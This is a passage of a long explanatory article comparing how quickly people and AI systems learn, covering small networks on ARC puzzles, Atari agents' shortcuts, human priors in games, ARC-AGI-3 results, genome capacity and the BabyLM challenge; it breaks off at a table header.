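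The small number of parameters probably isn't what limits this program's score. Four other evolved programs in the same comparison, with between 120,000 and 4 million parameters, scored between 1,562 and 1,739 in Asteroids, slightly less than the one with 3,000. (These sizes are rough. Khamesian and Malek give OpenAI ES about 120,000 parameters, while Cuccu and colleagues give it about 436,000 connections.) Agent57, which learns by gradient training, scored over 150,000. Evolution seems to train networks poorly for this game at any of these sizes, at least with the modest compute used in these experiments.

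Some tasks need an ability that a small design may lack, such as memory. Khamesian and Malek's method failed at a simulated car race in which the controller receives one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is going, so the controller needs memory to work out the speed, and theirs had no proper memory unit.

### Small recursive networks on ARC puzzles

In 2025, two small networks did surprisingly well on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

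The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and solved 40.3 per cent of the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored several large language models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, with less than 0.01 per cent of their parameters. *Less is More* won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

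TRM saves parameters by using the same small network again and again. It starts with the puzzle x, a first answer y and a set of working numbers z, and repeats two updates:

z ← f(x, y, z), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

where f is the network. It does this for up to 16 rounds, so that each round can correct mistakes in the previous answer.

Training and testing use a lot of computation. The training program makes 1,000 variants of every example pair by swapping colours, rotating or mirroring the grids, and shifting them. At test time, TRM solves 1,000 variants of the puzzle and takes a majority vote.

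In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a released copy of TRM to find out what its score depends on. It solved 40 per cent of 400 puzzles with the vote, compared with 29.25 per cent with a single attempt at the original puzzle. The repeated rounds mattered much less than one would expect from the design. With the vote, accuracy was already 38.25 per cent after the first recursion step, and further steps raised it only to 40.5 per cent.

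TRM receives a learned code for each puzzle along with the grids. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the codes with a blank or with those of other puzzles, accuracy fell to zero, even though TRM still received the grids. They suggest that the code may select a program for that particular puzzle, which the small network then runs, but they didn't look inside the network to check. If they are right, much of what TRM has learned is in the table of codes, which isn't counted in the 7 million parameters that people usually quote. The size quoted for the six-neuron controller similarly leaves out its dictionary.

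TRM's dependence on codes also limits how it can deal with a new puzzle. A code is useful only after training has adjusted it, so TRM has to train on the new puzzle's own examples, whereas a person usually just looks at them. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes doing this training within the 12 hours of computing that the ARC-AGI-2 competition allows. Updating the codes alone doesn't seem to be enough, and the network's weights have to change as well.

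Even the single-attempt score of 29.25 per cent is still impressive for a network of this size. Roye-Azar and colleagues also trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the plain ARC examples, and it solved about 2 per cent. They deliberately kept that training simple, so this may not be the best a large model can do, but it shows that a thousand times as many parameters won't make up for a design poorly suited to the task.

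### Living neurons that play Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish could learn a simplified version of Pong. They grew about 800,000 neurons, from human stem cells or mouse embryos, on a chip covered with electrodes. The game had one paddle and no opponent. Electrical pulses signalled where the ball was, and activity in certain areas of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a short, predictable pulse after a hit and several seconds of irregular stimulation after a miss. The average rally became longer within 20-minute sessions, but not in cultures that got no feedback.

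Members of the group later compared the cultures with DQN and two other standard learning methods, A2C and PPO. They gave each program about as many rallies as a culture plays in a session, and the cultures did better. But the programs were easy to beat with so little play. DQN was built to learn from tens of millions of steps, and 20 minutes of play at the usual Atari rate is only 18,000. The comparison didn't include any program designed to learn from little play, such as SPR or EfficientZero. The cultures also remained poor players, and their rallies typically ended after a hit or two.

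The experiment is weak evidence about network size as well. A culture of 800,000 neurons is small compared with a brain, but if each neuron forms only 100 connections, the culture has 80 million synapses, almost 50 times the number of parameters in DQN.

### What the networks have learned

A network can get a high score with a much simpler rule than a person would use. In Atari Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. A network can therefore return the ball by tracking the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the network don't show this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

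Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts by changing the games. The games' source code isn't public, so they overwrote values in the emulated console's memory during play. They made over 200 variations, most of which should be no harder for a person than the original. The programs they tested had trained only on the original games, usually for 200 million frames. Most use DQN's 2015 network, but IMPALA uses a more complex network. The table shows some of their scores before and after a change.

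| Game | Change | DQN before | DQN after | IMPALA before | IMPALA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball flies away from it | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the side | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
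| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 5,431 | 198 | 281 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 59,269 | 235,031 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

DQN went from winning Pong by 19 points to losing by 15 when its opponent became easier to beat. Following the opponent's paddle probably takes far fewer parameters than predicting how the ball will move, so a small network's success at ordinary Pong is poor evidence about how large a network has to be to understand the game.

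Some of these drops are better evidence than others. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, the program can't earn those points however well it plays, so the size of the drop partly reflects the missing points. It could still collect fruit and reach the joey, though, so a score near zero suggests that it had never learned the aim of the game. Boxing and Space Invaders are cleaner tests, because the same points are available before and after the change. In Space Invaders, people often don't notice that the shields have moved.

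The failures aren't universal either. Both programs did much better in Star Gunner when the flying enemies stopped moving, and IMPALA's average across all variations stayed above the expert human level. But IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also tested with people.

For that comparison, they recruited about 130 people online, aged 18 to 73, and gave each person one game. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version followed by the altered one, for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

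The test favours people in two ways. They could keep learning as they played the altered game, while the programs' parameters were fixed. They also always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice. A fairer test would let the programs train for 15 minutes on the altered version too. But practice can hardly explain the whole gap, because people would need very little of it to cope with a red boxer.

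Giving programs the positions or outlines of objects instead of raw pixels helps with some of the failures. When Blüml and colleagues tested such programs, changes of colour barely affected most of them. In the Pong test, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 with pixels as input, but only from 18 to 12 with objects. Most of the object-based programs still did badly when the game itself changed, for example when the cars in Freeway stopped.

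The study did not test EfficientZero or BBF, so it doesn't show how they would cope. Their Pong opponent follows the ball in the same predictable way, and two hours of play against it does not require them to learn to play without relying on its movement.

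## What prior knowledge does for fast learning

People can cope with a red boxer immediately because they already know that changing a thing's colour rarely changes what it does. They bring many other expectations to a new game, such as that unsupported things will fall, spikes will hurt, and a key will open a door. These are all priors, which are anything a learner knows or assumes before it meets the task.

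People may learn games quickly almost entirely because of their prior knowledge. If so, their speed is poor evidence that the brain has a better learning algorithm than a neural network. EfficientZero's two hours of play would also look more impressive than the tester's, since the program started from random weights. Researchers have tested this explanation by preventing people from using prior knowledge and by giving it to machines.

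### Games that hide what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Touching a hazard sends the player back to the start. The researchers told players to finish as fast as they could but didn't tell them the goal.

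They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same layout and shortest route. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. The table gives the averages. The last column counts the different game states a player reached, which shows how much of the game they had to explore.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
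| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
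| All of this visual information hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Plain blocks hide what each object means. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The decoys hurt performance more because players no longer know which objects are worth visiting. Dubey and colleagues also made one version with the whole game turned sideways, so that gravity pulled across the screen, and another with the arrow keys reversed. Each change raised the time to about three minutes.

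General assumptions therefore seem to matter more than specific facts. Knowing that keys open doors helps less than assuming that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. People can also use one clue to make up for another that is missing. The decoys and the mismatched platforms, encountered in separate games, add about 12 minutes in total, whereas hiding everything at once adds 18.

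The 20-minute figure is probably too low. Many players gave up on the hardest version, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Many of those who finished said they had to memorize the route.

Even these players could still use much of what they knew. Gravity still pulled downwards and the left arrow still moved the character left. Players also knew that games have goals, that some figure would respond to the keys, and that progress in a platform game often means going up. Dubey and colleagues made another version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard, although they had played the game hundreds of times.

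### What the same changes did to a learning program

Dubey and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning program without human priors to test whether the new graphics simply made the game harder to see. If so, the program should get slower too. The main game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one with similar changes. The program needed about 4 million actions to solve the original version, and plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space made no significant difference.

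The program took nearly twice as long when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike. It uses a convolutional network, so whatever it learns about a ladder in one corner also applies to a similar ladder in another. The assumption that similar things behave alike is part of its design. EfficientZero's network is also convolutional, so it too starts with some prior knowledge, even though its initial weights are random.

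People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, some 1,300 times fewer than the program. In the larger game, hiding all the visual clues made people 11 times slower, so that they took 20 minutes. At the same rate of play, that is roughly 60,000 actions, still more than 60 times fewer than the program needed for an easier game. The priors that Dubey and colleagues removed therefore explain much of the gap but leave much of it unexplained. The priors that remained may account for the rest, or people may have a better way of learning.

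The program used for comparison may also have been weak. It dates from 2017, before any network could learn Atari games in two hours. Newer programs might not do well on this game either, though, because it gives a single reward at the very end, and EfficientZero does badly on games with rare rewards.

Priors can also slow people down or make them stop too early. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a simple game that showed a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

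### How quickly people learn Atari games

DeepMind's human scores don't show how quickly the tester improved. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recorded how people's scores rose during their first 15 minutes of play. They recruited 71 people for Frostbite and 18 or 19 each for Venture, Amidar and Star Gunner. None of them had played their game before.

People scored above random play within the first minute. In every game except Amidar, they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes. That suggests the tester didn't need the full two hours, and that EfficientZero is slower than people even on many games where its final score matches theirs. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly the new players reached the tester's level, because each point on their curves is a person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average.

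Tsividis and colleagues also tested which knowledge helps in Frostbite. One group played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into coloured smudges. They averaged 417 points in their first game, compared with 356 for people who saw the normal screen, a difference well within chance. People who read the original instruction manual before playing averaged 1,848, and those who watched a good player for a minute and a half averaged 1,144.

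Differences between the two games may explain why the blurring result seems to conflict with what Dubey and colleagues found. In the platform game, a key works as it would in real life. In Frostbite, a bird pushes the player backwards, which nobody would guess from knowing about real birds. The ice floes and the igloo also stayed recognizable in the blurred version. Scores in first games vary so much (the average for the normal screen could plausibly lie anywhere from 167 to 545) that the experiment would have missed a moderate effect.

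The manual helped far more than familiar pictures did. It explains how the objects behave and what the player has to achieve, so people seem to learn quickly by building a set of rules for the game and using them to plan.

### A program with objects, physics and goals built in

Members of the same group turned this idea into a program called EMPA, short for Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, gave it a small language for describing video games. A description in this language has three parts:

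- The kinds of object in the game and how each one moves. An object may stand still, fly in a straight line, wander, chase something or avoid it.
- What happens when two kinds of object touch. One might push, destroy, pick up or transform the other.
- How the game ends, which is always when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. For example, the player may win when no butterflies are left.

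EMPA learns a game by finding the description that best explains what it has seen. It uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) · p(θ)

Here θ is a description, s is the sequence of screens so far and a is the sequence of actions. The left side is the probability of the description given those screens and actions. It is proportional to how well the description predicts the screens, multiplied by how probable the description was beforehand. EMPA initially treats all descriptions as equally probable, so its prior knowledge about games comes from which descriptions the language allows.

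With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. Picking one takes only about 125 yes-or-no answers, because each answer can halve the possibilities. If each step of play supplied just one answer, a few hundred steps would be enough. EfficientZero, by contrast, has to learn the values of roughly three million weights, most of which have no particular meaning at the start of training.

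EMPA also chooses its experiments by looking for kinds of object it has never seen touch each other and planning a route that will make them touch. Its planner simulates moves using the current best description of the game, and gives higher scores to simulated situations that reach subgoals or get closer to them.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Twenty people played each game, and every object was a plain block in a random colour, so neither the people nor the program could use pictures as clues. The measure of learning speed was

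κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

People usually finished within 1,000 steps, so fast learning doesn't depend on recognizing familiar objects. EMPA learned faster than people on about two thirds of the games, and was within a factor of ten of their speed on 79 of the 90. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times slower than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times slower on 22. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two and never won the others.

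Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that Double DQN is a weak comparison, because it moves at random for longer than most people need to finish. They didn't compare EMPA with SPR or EfficientZero. EMPA also has two large advantages. It receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it never has to find them in an image. The games are also written in the same language EMPA uses for its descriptions, so it almost never meets a rule it can't express. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well.

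The experiment still shows that suitable priors can make a thousandfold difference in learning speed without a large network. But knowing about objects isn't enough. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned experiments with random exploration, EMPA failed about as often as Double DQN, even though it kept its whole language of objects and rules.

A later program from the AI company VERSES, described in *AXIOM* (2025), starts from pixels. It assumes that the screen consists of objects, each with a position, colour and size, and that each object moves in a simple way, such as in a straight line, until something changes its motion. One part of the program assigns every pixel to an object. Another keeps a list of motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. A third learns when an object switches from one motion to another, for example when it comes close to a certain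 kind of object.

AXIOM adds a new object or motion to its model when the existing ones don't account for its input, and merges those that turn out to be the same. It learns from one frame at a time, without gradients or replay, and has fewer parameters than the deep networks it is compared with. The company reports that AXIOM learns games within 10,000 steps, a tenth of the Atari 100k budget, and beats popular deep-learning programs after that many steps.

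However, VERSES designed the ten test games itself, and their objects fit the assumptions built into AXIOM. Each object is a sprite of a single colour that moves smoothly and rarely interacts with others. AXIOM also scored higher on most of the games when the researchers set the distance at which objects affect each other by hand for each game, instead of letting the program learn it. The results are therefore good evidence that accurate priors save data and computation, but weak evidence that AXIOM would do well on Atari.

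### Language models in unfamiliar games

Programmers wrote EMPA's priors by hand, but a network can also acquire them through pretraining. The clearest test of this so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation also runs the ARC puzzles that TRM solved.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on knowledge that people acquire very early, for example that objects persist, that things bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid anything resembling an existing game.

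The score depends on how many actions a player uses in each level. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. For a level that takes a good human player h actions and the program a actions, the program gets

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A program that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A program that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

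Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by some people, though a typical person might well fail several.

At release, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, mainly because it finished hardly any levels. The squared formula penalises slow play heavily, but the foundation stops a program once it has used five times the usual human number of actions, so a finished level normally earns at least about 4 per cent.

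By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test used ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes screens to a model and sends its moves back. This harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model write notes to carry forward. Models tested at release could also pass their written reply on to the next turn, so the earlier score of 0.50 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent are reasonably comparable.

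Astra got its more publicised score of 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set the 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with retained reasoning and condensed histories, which tripled its scores.

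The Provider Adapter is therefore unsuitable for measuring progress since March, but it may be the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. With it, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. It still scored 96.7 per cent with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. This suggests that much of its speed in learning these games comes from pretraining combined with a good memory of the session, rather than from long deliberation.

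In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warn that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's tests suggest that memory is the main reason the two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

It is harder to rule out that Astra had practised on something similar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models probably did this with the older ARC puzzles, because a model can generate puzzles of the same kind, solve them, and train on millions of the solutions. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had never mentioned it. The foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-3 test games private and made them different from the public ones,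 so such practice would help less, though it would still help somewhat.

How much a model's priors from text help also seems to depend on the form of the task. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text games, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at release, needed 29 steps per level on the text versions, compared with 47 for people. The public games are easier than the private ones, and some of the spatial logic was lost in the change to text. Even so, the early models probably failed partly because they read the grids badly.

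Networks can also make progress on these games without pretraining. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a score of 12.58 per cent for StochasticGoose, a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, in an early trial of ARC-AGI-3. The trial came before the full set of games existed, so the score can't be compared directly with the language models' scores.

Astra shows that learned priors can let a machine learn an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs. It doesn't show that such learning takes little computation, because the score doesn't count the computation used in pretraining or between moves. Running the semi-private games once on the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

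Pretraining does not make every later kind of learning fast. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that an educated person can pick up a new programming language without help from a hundred professors, while a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert-made data for each new skill. Reinforcement learning can involve hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problem, when a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Pretrained models seem to learn quickly within a session, while their weights stay fixed, but slowly when training has to change the weights.

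### How much knowledge fits in a genome

People learn some of their priors in childhood and may inherit others. A common reply to comparisons between people and networks is that evolution did the pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. However, a person can inherit only as much of the result as fits in the genome.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to store, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which counts a byte for each base pair.) Storing one bit for each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Storing 16 bits for each, a common precision for network weights, would take 200 terabytes. The genome also has to encode the rest of the body, and only one or two per cent of it codes for proteins, although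 other parts control when and where those proteins appear.

Evolution therefore can't have set the brain's synapse strengths one by one, the way pretraining sets a network's weights. But the genome's 750 megabytes could in principle store more than 60 networks the size of EfficientZero, whose roughly three million parameters take up 12 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. So the genome's limited capacity doesn't rule out detailed inherited circuits for a few important tasks.

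In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most of what animals do comes from wiring they are born with. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without being taught. The genome has ample room to specify every connection in a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, but not in a large brain. Zador therefore suggests that genes contain compact wiring rules, which development applies repeatedly. He calls the limit on what the genome can specify the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it favours rules general enough to be useful in many situations.

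That fits the pattern in the platform game, where the most general assumptions helped players most. A short wiring rule could make a brain treat connected, moving patches as objects, but it could hardly encode the fact that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that the assumptions that mattered most in their game also appear earliest in infants. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and become good at recognizing particular objects only at around 18 to 24 months. An early ability isn't necessarily innate, though, because a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, far longer than EfficientZero spends on a game.

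Zador's argument is strongest for animals that can fend for themselves soon after birth. Human babies can't, and people later learn things that no ancestor did, such as algebra and video games. Innate wiring may well explain why people can learn these skills quickly, but the skills themselves aren't innate.

Another view is that evolution mainly supplied the brain's overall architecture and its reward functions, the innate rules for what counts as good or bad. Patel leans towards this view and reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the reward functions the more important discovery. A reward function can be very short and still save a lot of learning. A newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. This rule directs the duckling's learning to the right example, so the genome doesn't need to encode what she looks like.

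Curiosity is the innate reward with the best experimental support. The program that solved Dubey and colleagues' small game received an extra reward for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. A3C, a standard method without that reward, didn't come close to solving the game in 10 million steps. Agent57 also used rewards for novelty to beat the human score on all 57 Atari games. Such rewards fit in a few lines of code, so programmers could give them to machines without repeating evolution, but rewards that guide social behaviour may be much harder to copy.

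Reward functions probably don't explain the whole gap, though. The curious program still needed 4 million actions, and Agent57 needed 41 years of play. Byrnes has written at length about innate rewards, but he attributes most of the difference to a way of learning that nobody has discovered yet.

### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and others say 30. Both figures are somewhat low, since many American states require 40 to 50 hours of supervised driving before licensing a teenager. Even 50 hours is far less than the driving experience behind a self-driving car. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance system switched on.

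Teenagers may learn to drive quickly because they already know most of what driving requires. At 15 waking hours a day, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for nearly 88,000 hours, so 30 hours of lessons add about 0.03 per cent. By the first lesson, a teenager can judge distances and speeds, and can guess that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. They mostly still need to learn how the car responds and what the rules are.

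Patel replies that even if those 16 years count as training data, the gap is still a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours, which is 3,800 times the hours a teenager has been awake. Waymo's 200 million miles take only about 75 times those waking hours. Both companies also train their systems in simulation, which would raise the totals, but most of the real miles are uneventful and the systems probably learned very little from them.

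Self-driving cars also have to meet a higher standard than teenagers. A newly licensed teenager is among the most dangerous drivers on the road, and a company couldn't sell a car that drove like one. Companies use much of their data to train cars for rare emergencies that a teenager hasn't learned to handle.

Byrnes argues that if any existing algorithm could match the teenager after the same years of experience, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did. That is a reason to think people have something besides prior knowledge, but it isn't conclusive, because a car's computer may be too small to hold what such an algorithm would learn. Tesla's widely used current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses.

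The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering estimates a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried it. If it worked with two years of round-the-clock driving, the program would need almost 600 times as many hours at the wheel as the teenager, but only a fifth as much total experience.

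## A child's words and a language model's training data

A person can learn a simple game in minutes or hours, while a first language takes years. The gap in data between people and networks looks far wider for language than for simple games. A child has heard about 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

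### Counting the words

The child's total is a rough extrapolation from recordings of children between 2 and 48 months old, who heard a few million words from adults each year. At four million a year, a child would hear 48 million by age 12. Other children, television and reading add to that, so 100 million is a reasonable round number, but a particular child's total could easily be half or double that.

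Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that people hear or read about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, that makes

2,000 × 15 × 365 × 18 ≈ 197 million

words by adulthood, which he rounds to 200 million.

Among open models, DeepSeek-V3 also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. These models therefore trained on 75,000 to 400,000 times as much language as a person encounters, depending on the model and the human total used. Patel's figure of "close to a million fold" holds only for a model trained on about 200 trillion tokens. The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their totals, so he may be right about some of those. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average, but correcting for that changes the ratio much less than the uncertainty about the child's word count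 does.

A bigger problem with comparing the two totals is that the child and the model end up with different abilities. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, which no 13-year-old can do. Because they don't reach the same level, the ratio of the totals doesn't measure sample efficiency. Training a network on as many words as a child encounters and testing what it learns would be more informative.

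### What networks learn from 100 million words

Researchers have run this experiment every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of texts, though entrants can use their own. The 2025 collection contained about 29 million words of speech to and around children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia and 9 million from adult conversations.

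Entrants can use networks of any size. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules limit words but not FLOP, much like those of Atari 100k. Since 2025, however, leaderboard entries have had to stop training after about ten passes through the data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this limit in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. More computation was associated with better results in 2024, and they consider it implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times.

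*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest full results; the fourth round ends in late October 2026. The networks do best at grammar. One test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checks whether the network gives the correct one a higher probability. Some networks trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so most of the apparent gap in data disappears on this test.

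The entries did much worse on tests of meaning and use. They scored below 60 per cent on questions about basic physical and social facts, where guessing would give 50. They also did worse than both people and the large Llama model on reading-comprehension and inference tasks. One award-winning paper at the workshop tested whether networks can detect when a speaker is uninformative or irrelevant, and found that those trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

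The networks also could not do in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test every skill by prompting, but had to train the networks further on some tasks instead. They cite earlier work showing that the circuits for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A network that reads 100 million words ten times sees only 1 billion words, mostly repeats. GPT-6 Astra uses in-context learning to work out a new game within a session, so a language model's quickest way of learning seems to depend on first training on far more text than a child hears.

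The best results came from changes to the network's design or to what it has to predict, although the most popular idea among entrants was a curriculum, which starts with simple text and moves on to harder text. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in words hidden from a sentence, and the words it found hard were hidden more often. It scored 58.3, compared with 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which both fills in hidden words and predicts the next one. In the 100-million-word track, the winner scored 58.4, but GPT-BERT's best score was still higher at 63.0, only 5.7 points more than it scored with a tenth as many words.

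*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) had 18 teams. The winners of all three tracks used encoder-only networks, which process a whole passage at once instead of predicting it word by word.

Making training more like childhood has not helped much so far. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a network trained on dialogue did worse on almost every task than one of the organisers' own networks, which had learned from a larger model's corrections. The organisers' network had also trained on the full BabyLM data, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference. Other entrants had a larger model correct or grade what their network wrote, but none beat the best networks in the ordinary 100-million-word track. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own picture-and-text models. Choshen and colleagues have since dropped the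 separate tracks for both kinds of training.

These results don't show that 100 million words are too few for a machine. Entrants are mostly small academic groups, and GPT-BERT has only about 120 million parameters. Based on some estimates of the brain's computation, Choshen and colleagues also think the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does.

### Learning from a baby's point of view

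A child usually hears words while seeing, touching or doing something. To imitate part of this, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained the networks in *EgoBabyVLM* on 863 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. A speech-recognition program transcribed what people said, and the networks learned from the words and the accompanying video frames.

The researchers tried two common designs. CLIP+ learns which pictures and words belong together, while LLaVA learns to produce the words from the picture. They trained both on four collections of similar size, then tested them on nouns, adjectives and grammar with two-choice questions. They also measured how well the words fit the pictures in each collection, using an existing network to score each real pair and the same words with randomly chosen pictures. The fit in the table is the difference between the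 two sets of scores, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

| Training data | Fit | CLIP+ (% correct) | LLaVA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
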